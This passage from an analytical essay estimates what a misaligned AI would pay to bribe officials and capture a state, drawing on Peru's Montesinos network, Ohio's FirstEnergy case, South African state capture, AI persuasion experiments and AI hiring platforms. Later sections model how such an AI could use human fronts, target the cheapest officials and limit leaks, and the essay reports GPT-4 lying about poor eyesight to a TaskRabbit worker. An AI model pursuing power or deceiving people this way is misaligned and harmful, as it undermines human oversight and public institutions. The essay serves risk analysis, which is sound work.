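| Each neighbour loses another $50,000 by voting "yes", whatever the result | $150,000 |
| The sale needs all three votes | $300,000 |

The second row shows the effect of a secret ballot, since the developer can't tell whose vote was decisive. The third resembles a parliament in which voters punish each member for how that member voted. The neighbours could also protect themselves by agreeing beforehand that anyone who votes "yes" must pay the others. Dal Bó thinks political parties partly serve this purpose, because they can discipline members who break an agreement. A second buyer would usually end free capture too.

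The Peruvian records contain no sign that Montesinos made offers of this kind, and such offers would not have suited him well. His defectors changed parties in public, so they lost support among voters whether or not their votes were decisive. He also wanted them to follow his instructions for a full five-year term, and a promise about decisive votes would have been much simpler to make for a single vote.

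A buyer can also save money with ordinary bribes. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) considers a committee of three in which nobody knows how much the others dislike a proposal. Suppose each member's loss if it passes is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $100,000. If the buyer bribes only two members, he needs both votes, so each bribe has to cover the largest possible loss and the total is $200,000.

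If the buyer bribes all three, a member's vote matters only when exactly one of the other two votes "yes". Suppose the others vote "yes" whenever their loss is below a fraction *v* of the maximum. The chance that exactly one of them does so is 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member whose own loss is right at that limit therefore expects "yes" to cost

*v* × 2*v*(1 − *v*)

of the maximum. This is never more than 8/27, or about $30,000. A slightly larger bribe is enough for everyone, and all three together cost about $89,000. In a large enough committee, the cheapest scheme involves bribing roughly half as many members again as the number of votes needed. For ten votes that means at least 14 bribes. Montesinos bought 12 defectors, or 17 people if the informants would also have voted as he wished.

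### Why television was expensive

Montesinos could choose which legislators to bribe, but he needed every television channel with a large audience, because any one he missed could have shown viewers what the others were hiding.

McMillan and Zoido explain the channels' prices with a bargaining model in which anyone can walk away. Suppose the silence of three channels is worth $4 million a month to a buyer, while the silence of only two is worth nothing. Any owner, or the buyer, can destroy the whole $4 million by refusing. The four therefore split it equally, so the buyer pays each owner $1 million and keeps $1 million. If the buyer needed four channels, each owner would get $800,000 and the buyer would pay $3.2 million in total. If the buyer needed ten, the buyer would keep only about $360,000.

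Montesinos's bargaining position was too strong for a legislator to get anything like this much. If a majority in Congress had also been worth $4 million a month to him and a member had asked for $1 million, he could have bought another member for $20,000 instead.

McMillan and Zoido also think television mattered more than the courts or Congress. One of Montesinos's generals said at a meeting, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything." McMillan and Zoido argue that people who object to a government's crimes have to guess whether others will join them, as soldiers do during a coup. When a crime is broadcast, millions of people learn of it, and each knows that the others have seen it too. On this account, controlling the judges would have been useless to Montesinos if television had stayed free, while controlling television was useful by itself and more useful if he also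 controlled the judges.

A simpler explanation is that the owners were rich, so a few thousand dollars would not have interested them. But their channels were heavily in debt, which probably made them easier to buy.

McMillan and Zoido conclude from the size of the bribes that the news media were the strongest check on the government. That may be right, but the bribes are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because their size depended on how easily Montesinos could replace the recipient as well as how much harm the recipient could do. If a single judge had been able to bar Fujimori from standing again, that judge could probably have asked for millions too.

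Refusing was dangerous. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he turned down $19 million for a veto over his news programmes. In 1997 his channel reported on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's income. The government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, and foreigners could not legally own a channel. A judge gave control to minority shareholders, who later signed the contract for $500,000 a month. Receipts show that two judges in the case took $5,000 and $6,000, but not what the money was for.

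If Ivcher's account is right, the courts let Montesinos get for $500,000 a month what he had failed to buy for $19 million. But the seizure set off protests in Lima and led to a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives. Fujimori also withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after it took up the case. The government could hardly have seized every channel this way, so the other owners kept some bargaining power.

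### What the monthly totals leave out

The state paid for most of this. By 2000 the intelligence service had a secret budget of about $1.5 million a month, and Montesinos could spend $1.1 million of it without accounting for it. Ministries and the armed forces supplied another $750,000 or so in unrecorded cash. His bookkeeper said the total coming in was $8 million to $9 million a month, some of it from state contracts and arms deals. Prosecutors later estimated that Fujimori's government had embezzled more than $600 million.

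Some of the rewards did not come from the bribery fund. Government spending on advertising rose by 52 per cent between 1997 and 1999, and media companies could settle unpaid taxes by running government advertisements for free. Montesinos persuaded a bank to refinance $13 million or $14 million that two channels owed it, and in return he solved the banker's tax problem. He also helped legislators and channel owners with their court cases.

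The judges were cheap to bribe partly because the government could dismiss many of them. By 1997, 73 per cent of Peru's judges had only provisional posts, so a judge offered $5,000 a month could also be threatened with dismissal, which cost Montesinos nothing. He could also send some sensitive cases to friendly judges in the lower courts, and in the Supreme Court he needed three votes out of five.

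Montesinos also tapped the phones of allies and enemies, and his staff monitored the news all day to check that the television channels were keeping their side of the bargain. His agents hid cameras in a brothel and used the recordings for blackmail. Anyone he had filmed taking a bribe risked exposure if they turned against him, and monthly payments gave them a further reason to stay loyal. These methods largely solved the problem Landes and Posner described, that a buyer can't count on a politician to keep a promise.

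Fujimori's popularity may have mattered more than the bribes. Many Peruvians credited him with defeating the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, in a conflict that killed about 69,000 people. He had also ended inflation of more than 7,000 per cent a year. Although observers widely considered the 2000 election rigged, his party had real support and won 51 seats before Montesinos bribed any members of Congress. A buyer starting with no seats would have needed to bribe 61 members for a majority instead of ten, and would soon have run out of members willing to sell their votes cheaply.

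### How the network collapsed

On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, showed reporters a video of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Nobody knows who took the video from Montesinos's office. Channel N, a small cable channel, broadcast it repeatedly.

Channel N was the only private television channel Montesinos had not bribed. It had only tens of thousands of viewers, and it belonged to *El Comercio*, a profitable newspaper that one family had controlled for a century. Montesinos may have thought the family would refuse, or that the channel was too small to matter. "What do I care about *El Comercio*?" he once said, pointing out that it printed only 80,000 copies while Channel 4 reached two million people.

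Montesinos told the owners of the other channels to play down the story and threatened to bring them down with him. They showed the film anyway, perhaps because too many people already knew about it. His bribes to them had failed when he most needed their help. In April 2000, one congressman had promised to follow Montesinos's instructions for five years, but the government fell apart less than five months later. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and police arrested Montesinos in Venezuela the following year.

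More than 1,400 people later faced charges over their dealings with the network. It is perhaps surprising that bribery involving so many people stayed hidden so long. The films had protected Montesinos by frightening the people in them, but they also made his crimes easy to prove.

### Ohio and South Africa

In Ohio, a company without police or secret funds captured a smaller part of a government. The electricity company FirstEnergy gave more than $60 million to Generation Now, a nonprofit that was run by the state politician Larry Householder and did not have to name its donors. FirstEnergy later admitted these payments were bribes, according to the Brennan Center's *US v Householder*. The money helped to elect Householder's allies and make him Speaker of the Ohio House. WOSU (2025) reported that he used that position in 2019 to pass House Bill 6, which included a bailout of two nuclear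 plants, and that he then opposed a campaign to repeal it.

The rescue was worth $1 billion by most accounts, though Law360's *Ex-FirstEnergy Execs Face New Bribery Charges After Mistrial* puts it at $1.3 billion, so it would have returned 17 to 22 times what FirstEnergy paid. Householder spent a little over $500,000 on himself, or less than 1 per cent of the total, including on his credit card debt and his holiday home in Florida. Much of the rest went on politics, and he argued on appeal that the payments were lawful campaign contributions.

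The Sixth Circuit appeals court's opinion describes FirstEnergy making payments of $250,000 at a time in 2017, two years before the bill, and a meeting at which executives wanted to know whether their money was being well spent. The company backed a Speaker who could build a majority and decide what it voted on, rather than buying legislators' votes one by one. The House still passed the final version by only 51 votes to 38, one more than the 50 it needed.

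Prices in Ohio also varied widely with the seller's position. One of Householder's associates was accused of paying $15,000 for inside information about the repeal campaign. FirstEnergy paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist, shortly before he became the state's chief utility regulator. Prosecutors call this a bribe for later favours but have not secured a conviction over it. Randazzo died while facing charges. In March 2026, a jury could not agree on a verdict against two former FirstEnergy executives. Jurors had struggled with whether Randazzo counted as a public official when he received the money. A grand jury indicted both executives again that June, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026).

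The FBI arrested Householder a year after the law passed, and he is serving a 20-year sentence. Because the bribery had been exposed, legislators repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021, before customers had paid any of it. FirstEnergy agreed to a $230 million penalty.

In South Africa the buyers got much more out of the state. A judicial inquiry led by Raymond Zondo from 2018 to 2022 examined the influence of the Gupta brothers, businessmen close to President Jacob Zuma. It linked about 57 billion rand of public spending (roughly $4 billion) to what South Africans call state capture. Nearly all of this came from the state electricity supplier, Eskom, and the state transport company, Transnet. Zuma and the Guptas deny wrongdoing.

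As in Peru, public money helped pay for the influence. The inquiry found that because Zuma could choose ministers and company directors, people who would help the Guptas ended up in charge of large contracts, and the contracts then brought in more money. Bribing each board separately would have been slower and riskier.

The finance ministry was a serious obstacle because it could block spending that other departments wanted. Mcebisi Jonas, the deputy finance minister, testified that a member of the family offered him 600 million rand (about $45 million) in 2015 to become finance minister and cooperate. He refused and later told the public. Nobody paid this sum, so it is weak evidence of what it costs to bribe a minister, but a very high offer makes sense for a post with that much power to block spending. Zuma dismissed the finance minister that December and appointed a little-known member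 of parliament. The rand fell so sharply that four days later Zuma had to replace the new minister with Pravin Gordhan, a former finance minister whom investors trusted.

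## Whether an AI would pay more or less than a state does

According to Mcebisi Jonas, the Guptas offered him the finance ministry as well as money, which was credible only because their friend the president appointed ministers. An AI with the same fortune and no friendly president could offer only the money. But it could do much of the work of finding and managing paid helpers more cheaply than a state can. No misaligned AI is known to have bribed an official, so the evidence comes from related cases. That evidence suggests an AI would pay ordinary prices for small jobs, but well above the recorded prices for commanders and anyone else who would need protection if the scheme failed.

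### What could raise the price

People who help a state can hope for refuge. Shor ran his Moldovan network from Russia, and the CIA hid Zahedi after the first coup attempt failed. By the formula used for Gill, an official who would lose $1 million if convicted, and who puts the chance of conviction at 30 per cent, should accept at least $300,000. An escape route that works half the time would lower that minimum to $150,000, and an AI that couldn't offer one would have to pay the other $150,000 in cash.

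Refuge is worth little to a seller like Gill or Ames, who doesn't expect to be caught, but a great deal to an officer who joins a coup.

People would also have less reason to trust an AI's promise to pay than a state's. An intelligence service that expects to recruit for decades has a reason to honour its debts, and the KGB kept paying Ames for years. States sometimes cheat too, and Dylan Earl's Wagner contact refused to pay for the warehouse fire. But an AI with no record of paying would probably have to pay upfront or in small instalments.

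Some people might refuse money if they knew it came from an AI. The nearest evidence is about political campaigning. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. People who read that the campaign would use a chatbot rated the contact more than half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale than people who read about a human campaigner. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it, but were just as willing to take part. Disapproval may therefore add less to what an AI has to pay than one would expect, although the experiment did not ask anyone to consider committing a crime.

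Banks are another obstacle because in most countries they must identify their customers and the people who control any company that opens an account. The checks are uneven. In an experiment published in 2014, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as clients and wrote to more than 3,700 firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Even so, an AI would usually need a real person to pass the checks at some point, and that person would want payment for the risk.

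### What could lower it

Patient personal contact is expensive for a state because it takes trained officers' time. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran short political chats with an AI model, and the computing cost about five cents per conversation. A CIA station chief spent five years developing agents in Tehran. One such chat a day for that long would cost about $90.

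A little evidence suggests that such contact can build trust. In a small experiment in 2025 on how romance scams work, Gilad Gressel and colleagues had volunteers exchange messages for a week with both a person and an AI agent. At the end, 46 per cent did what the AI asked, while 18 per cent did what the person asked. But the request was harmless, and the volunteers had no superiors or colleagues to warn them. Intelligence officers also meet their best sources in person, which an AI can't do without a human helper.

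An AI could also approach many people at once and pay whoever will accept the least. If the minimum prices of a group of interchangeable officials are spread evenly between zero and $1 million, a buyer who picks one at random will pay $500,000 on average, while the cheapest of nine will accept about $100,000. But if each person approached has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one of the nine will. The method is useless when the buyer needs one particular person, as with René Schneider in Chile.

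An AI would get around people's refusal to deal with it by acting through a human front, and the historical evidence that this works is fairly good. Gregg Bergersen thought his information was going to Taiwan when it was going to China. In a safety test OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4, with researchers' help, asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

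Using a front adds expense and risk, however. Brokers in Taiwan kept some of the money meant for voters, and Nishad Singh, who put his name on FTX's donations, testified against Sam Bankman-Fried, who had supplied the money. A front who discovers that the client is an AI could keep all the money, because an AI has no legal rights.

An AI could also offer things other than cash. Shulman's suggestion that it would trade technology for a government's support is untested. Offering free work is more realistic today. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbying mostly helps legislators do what they already want, an AI could supply the same research and draft legislation as lobbyists do, at almost no cost and in many cases lawfully.

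### How well AI persuades people

If an AI could talk people into helping, it would not need to pay them as much. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest test of AI persuasion. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

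Talking to a model changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a short message it had written. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point to the effect, which counts against the idea that an AI would succeed by finding the perfect argument for each target.

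In a companion study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots had a larger effect than the average political advertisement. The effect reached double digits in a similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because voters had weaker opinions about the drugs than about Trump.

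More recent models persuade better than skilled people do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers earning £140 an hour. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. It lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, so the advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. In a separate test, participants could keep a £1 bonus or give it to Save the Children, and AI raised more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

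| Experiment | Immediate effect of AI | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues, 2025 | 9 to 12 points for leading models | 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| US presidential candidates, 2024 | 2 to 3 points | About a third after a month |
| British political issues, AI against experts | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Gifts to Save the Children | 21 pence of each £1 | Nothing detectable after about four and a half months |

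Getting people to act seems to be different from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

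### What it costs to persuade someone

Chen, Kalla and colleagues also estimated the cost of persuading a voter outside a survey. They bought $199.74 of advertisements from Meta, Facebook's parent company, inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. If each conversation had the lasting five-point effect they had seen in their survey experiment, the cost was $74 per persuaded voter. Recruiting people through a paid survey site lowered this to $48. They estimated that ordinary video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter.

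The comparison depends on Chen and colleagues' very uneven assumption that the chatbot would keep all of its survey effect in the real world and advertisements only 1 per cent of theirs. The 12 experts they consulted gave a median guess of 14 per cent for advertisements. If both kept 14 per cent, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot $340 to $530. The chatbot figure is probably too high, since people who choose to talk to it are paying attention, and $7 looks far too low compared with the field results described earlier.

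The models have also improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in an experiment that chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 points, while a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5.

The main difficulty is getting people to talk to a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would win about 57,000 votes. That is more than Biden's combined margin of 43,000 in the three closest states in 2020, but the votes would be spread across the country.

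### Why this says little about bribery

The participants in these experiments took no risk. Most were paid volunteers giving an opinion, and those in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A colonel listening to a plot would risk prison, and could ask other officers whether what he had heard was true.

Even an effect as large as those in the surveys would leave an officer's price high. If an AI raised his estimate of a coup's chances by 12.9 points, from 10 per cent to 22.9, his price in the earlier example would fall from $4.4 million to $3.6 million. If only 1.9 points of that change lasted, his price would soon return to almost $4.3 million.

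The petition results may be more relevant to recruitment than the opinion scores. They suggest that AI is good at getting people to act on views they already hold, and recruits who already believe in a cause sometimes ask for no money, as Ana Montes did. But signing a petition is very different from being recruited, and no ethical experiment could directly test whether the results extend that far.

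### AI agents that pay people

In February 2026, the software engineers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. An agent can search profiles, post a task and release payment when a worker sends proof. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an early listing that offered $100 to hold up a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign".

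The platform attracted many more workers than jobs. It claimed 776,000 sign-ups by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and the site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) reports that the platform had about 590,000 workers by March and that, according to Tani, they had done some 5,500 jobs, or one for every 107 workers. If the typical job paid $25, the median price that researchers found in February, all the work done by March was worth about $140,000.

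It is also unclear how many of the employers were AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 public listings on 20 February and found that software had posted 99 of them, although a person may have been directing it. The site labelled all 99 posters "human", so workers could not reliably tell which listings came from software. At the end of May, YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, counted 779 listings for actual tasks. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and these came from 20 account names. Employers had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings, and two rival sites had almost no listings.

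The *Wired* reporter Reece Rogers offered his services at $5 an hour, heard from nobody, and then applied for jobs himself. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He earned nothing in two days. According to Becher's summary of his account, human founders seemed to be directing supposedly independent bots to advertise their companies. One of the two researchers who studied the February listings followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent a screenshot, but never received any money.

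RentAHuman shows that many people will sign up to work for an AI and compete for small, mostly lawful jobs at low prices. The 303 February listings attracted more than 50,000 applications. There is no evidence from the site that an AI can get people to do anything dangerous, or that it can reliably get them to do a simple errand such as delivering flowers.

AI agents that control money have also had trouble keeping it. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude started with about $1,000 and lost more than $200, partly because staff talked it into discounts. Later that year, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded another version to give away its stock, including a games console. An AI this easy to manipulate would overpay for bribes too. Models have improved a great deal since, so these losses are a poor guide to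 how a current model would bargain.

An AI could get its first money from gifts rather than trading. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. The chatbot then promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and admirers sent it coins that were soon worth more than $1 million, though its human creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet.

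### Whether AI workers would make bribes unnecessary

In Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenario, machines replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, so there would be no need to bribe them. In 2026 AI does a growing share of the work in armies and governments, but people still make most of the decisions that someone seizing power would depend on.

| Institution | Work that AI or robots now do | Whose cooperation a plotter would still need |
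|---|---|---|
| Army | Flying drones for part of a mission, sorting images, suggesting targets | Commanders, and the troops who hold buildings and make arrests |
| Legislature | Research, summaries, drafting | Members who vote |
| Courts | Legal research, drafting | Judges who sign rulings |
| Broadcasting | Editing, translation, some presenting | Owners and editors |

Automation has advanced most in jobs that a plotter would rarely need to buy. Montesinos paid the owners of Peru's television channels, so replacing their newsreaders with software would not have saved him money. Ukraine's army has used drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers without sending in infantry, but people operated the machines remotely. A capital city is harder to hold this way than a trench, because somebody has to guard ministries and control crowds for days.

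Military staff work is changing faster. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using the Maven targeting system needed about 20 people to match the output of a unit of about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A plotter would have far fewer people to win over, though each would be harder to replace.

The bargaining model used for Peru's television channels shows why the total cost of bribes might not fall in proportion to the number of people bribed. Suppose a scheme is worth $100 million and fails unless four people all help. They and the buyer split the value equally, so the buyer pays four bribes of $20 million, or $80 million in total. If AI takes over three of the four jobs, the one remaining person can demand half the value, so the buyer still pays $50 million.

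Automation can also create new people to bribe, because whoever maintains the system can change it or switch it off. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and promised it would free government contracts from corruption. Three months later a court ordered house arrest for the head of the state agency that had built Diella, who was suspected of rigging contracts.

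## Estimating a total: cost, failure and exposure

Even if machines did most of the work, an AI seeking power would still have to pay some people. The recorded prices allow a rough estimate of what that would cost in one country. The estimate has to include failed attempts, the expense of keeping control, and the chance that somebody reveals the plan. Many of the inputs are guesses, but the estimate can still show how much a lack of money would hold such an AI back, and which guesses matter most.

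### The cost of one success

The CIA's $1 million for Iran is about $12 million in 2024 prices. By O'Rourke's count, roughly 39 per cent of covert American attempts during the Cold War brought a US-backed government to power. If every attempt had cost as much as Iran, the cost per success would have been about $31 million ($12 million divided by 0.39).

Other ways of measuring the same operation give much higher figures.

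| How the Iranian operation is measured | One attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, by consumer prices | $12 million | $31 million |
| Budget, by average Iranian incomes | $40 million | $100 million |
| Total CIA spending, including aid to the new government, by consumer prices | $63 million | $160 million |
| Budget, by share of Iran's national output | $200 million | $510 million |

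None of these rows includes the cost of the American embassy, Britain's agents or the network the CIA had spent years building. If those cost four times as much as the operation, the last row would rise to $1 billion per attempt and $2.6 billion per success. The multiple of four is a guess, because nobody has published accounts of these costs.

The calculation also treats Iran as a typical attempt, when it was a cheap success. The failed landing at the Bay of Pigs cost about $46 million in 1961, or more than $480 million in 2024 prices. If four attempts in ten succeed and all ten cost $12 million, each success costs $30 million. If one of the failures instead costs as much as the Bay of Pigs, each success costs nearly $150 million.

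A cost per success is an average, so it is most useful to a buyer who can survive a failure and try again. The CIA could do that, and six independent attempts, each with a 39 per cent chance of success, would have given it a 95 per cent chance of at least one success for $72 million. A misaligned AI that people would shut down after its first failure would have a 61 per cent chance of being shut down on its first attempt, and another $60 million in reserve would not reduce that risk.

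### Keeping control

Montesinos had to pay about $43 million in bribes every year in Peru, or nearly $80 million in 2024 prices. That is more than twice the $31 million in the first row of the table. The bribes came to about 0.08 per cent of Peru's national output. The same share of a $400 billion economy, about the size of Iran's in the early 2020s, is $320 million a year.

The network took in $8 million to $9 million a month and spent less than half of it on bribes. Its income was about $100 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of output. The same share of a $400 billion economy would be $800 million a year.

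How much of the total a buyer must supply from its own funds depends on what it has captured. Montesinos paid his bribes mostly with public money. An AI that controlled a treasury could do the same and might need its own money only for the first year. An AI that had captured only a court or a regulator would have to keep paying from its own funds. Taking money from the state also involves accountants, ministers and suppliers, who would all learn something they could reveal.

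### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose a scheme pays *n* people for *t* years, and each of them has a chance *q* of exposing it in any one year. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − *q*. If they all decide independently, the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nt*).

The table applies this to two years of payments to the 17 opposition legislators Montesinos bribed, the 34 he might have needed to bribe if a rival had $1 million a month, and the roughly 1,400 people later charged over his network.

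| Yearly chance that one person exposes the scheme | 17 people | 34 people | 1,400 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 0.01 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 2.5 in 10,000 | 0.8 per cent | 1.7 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 29 per cent | 50 per cent | Almost 100 per cent |

Bribing more people than necessary can save money but still be a bad choice, because it raises the risk of exposure. At a 1 per cent leak rate, going from 17 people to 34 raises the chance of exposure from 29 per cent to 50 per cent.

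Peru's history gives mixed evidence about which row is right. If each of 1,400 people had a 1 per cent chance of exposing the network in a year, it would have lasted less than a month on average. It lasted for years, which suggests the middle row or lower. But the arrangement with the 17 legislators became public within five months of most of them signing, and even at the 1 per cent rate the chance of that was only 7 per cent. We can't tell from one case whether Montesinos was unlucky or legislators talk more than other people.

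Governments can raise the leak rate. McMillan and Zoido suggest offering immunity and cash to members of corrupt networks who come forward. If such an offer moved 17 people from the middle row to the bottom one, the chance of exposure would rise from under 1 per cent to 29 per cent. The government would pay only if somebody came forward.

### Where the leak rates come from

The two lower rates in the table are rounded from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which estimated them from three American secrets that came out. These were PRISM, the National Security Agency's collection of internet users' data; the Tuskegee study, in which public health officials withheld treatment from black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic science in criminal trials.

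Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards to the yearly chance that any one person would leak it. PRISM lasted six years, and Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it, which gives a chance of 4.09 in a million. Tuskegee gives almost the same rate. The forensic scandal involved at most 500 people over six years and gives 2.45 in 10,000, about 60 times as high.

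The chance of exposure in Grimes's model is

*L* = 1 − *e*^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Here *p* is the yearly leak chance per person and *N* is the number of people. For small groups, this gives nearly the same answer as the simpler formula. For large groups, it underestimates the chance of exposure because the model uses *φ*, the chance of at least one leak in a year, as the average number of leaks per year, which then can't exceed one however many people know. Grimes calculates that a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure after 3.7 years. The simpler formula gives 1.8 years.

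Using the PRISM rate, Grimes finds that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 per cent chance of exposure. The limit falls to about 42 people at the forensic scandal's rate, and to one person at a rate of 1 per cent a year. The risk of exposing a secret fund for bribing a few dozen officials could therefore be low or high, depending on which rate is right.

Critics have found many faults in the model. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that in the versions where conspirators die off, the total chance that the secret has come out falls over time. That is impossible, since a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Robbins considers this the model's biggest problem, but accepts that it hardly affected the original conclusions. Grimes's follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the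 unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids the error by adding up the risk over time. Robbins also objects that the headcounts are guesswork, since perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about PRISM. If 300 did, the leak rate per person would be 100 times higher, about 4 in 10,000.

A bias in the opposite direction may be just as large. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) points out that Grimes used only exposed secrets, and nobody knows how many others have stayed hidden. Grimes acknowledges that this could make the rates too high but expects the inflated headcounts to outweigh it, which can't be checked. The three cases also differ greatly from one another, and the Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, which no briber would do.

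Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who revealed these secrets were not conspirators. Edward Snowden, for example, found out about PRISM through his job. Hagen replies that they still worked for the institutions concerned, so size could matter, but the relevant number is how many people were in a position to find out. In a bribery scheme, these people would include secretaries, spouses and bank staff as well as those who took the money.

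Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, adds that arguments of this kind can't rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. Paying one official for one act would be one example, but capturing an institution usually requires recruiting new people as officials retire and lose elections.

### Why leaks are not independent

Both formulas assume that each person decides independently whether to talk, but in the cases described earlier, these decisions often depended heavily on one another. Once Channel N had shown the video of Montesinos paying a congressman, the other channels showed it too. After FTX collapsed, its executives had good reason to cooperate with prosecutors before their colleagues did.

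Some groups are also much more discreet than others. Suppose that in half of all schemes nobody ever talks, and in the other half each person has a 2 per cent chance of talking in a year. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of exposure over two years falls slightly for 17 people, from 29 per cent to 25 per cent. For 1,400 people it falls from near certainty to 50 per cent, because in half of the schemes nobody talks, however many people are involved. The members of a large network that survives for years may therefore have been carefully chosen or frightened into silence, so its survival is weak evidence of how long the next one would last.

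A scheme can also be exposed without any member deciding to reveal it. British police found Nathan Gill's messages on his phone, and Montesinos's own recordings became the evidence against him. Grimes leaves out discovery by outsiders. If outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of finding a scheme in any year, its chance of exposure over two years is at least 19 per cent, even if it pays only one person and that person never talks.

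A leak doesn't always end a scheme. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who revealed the FBI's forensic failures, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years before the scandal became public. In 1997 a Peruvian television channel reported on Montesinos's unexplained income, but he stayed in power for three more years. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A coup is one example. The Iranian plotters' plans leaked on 15 August 1953, but their side had won by the evening of 19 August.

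### Why the figure can't be multiplied up to the world

Two simple ways of estimating the price of controlling the world give answers more than 20 times apart, and neither is believable. The first multiplies the cost of one success by the number of countries. The United Nations has 193 members, and 193 successes at $31 million each would cost about $6 billion. The second scales by output. The CIA's budget was about 0.05 per cent of Iran's output. The same share of world output is about $55 billion, and dividing that by 0.39 gives about $140 billion.

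One reason is that great powers can pay to defend themselves. The United States spends about $100 billion a year on intelligence. In the Peruvian bidding example, a defender with $1 billion a month to spend would raise the price of a majority from $240,000 a month to about $1.15 billion, even if the buyer could bribe all 69 opposition members. With a defender that rich, the price depends almost entirely on how much the defender will spend.

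The CIA also acted for a country far stronger than Iran or Guatemala, while a private buyer could not threaten the United States or China with invasion. There is no recorded case of a foreign buyer taking control of a great power through secret payments, so the total can't be estimated by dividing the cost of one attempt by a known success rate.

Rich democracies have been hard to overthrow for other reasons too. McMillan and Zoido cite research by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and colleagues that found no democracy with an income per head above $10,000 (in 2000 prices) had ever become an autocracy. Peru's income per head in 2000 was $4,600. But in 2020 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, classified Hungary as an autocracy, even though its income was well above that $10,000 threshold.

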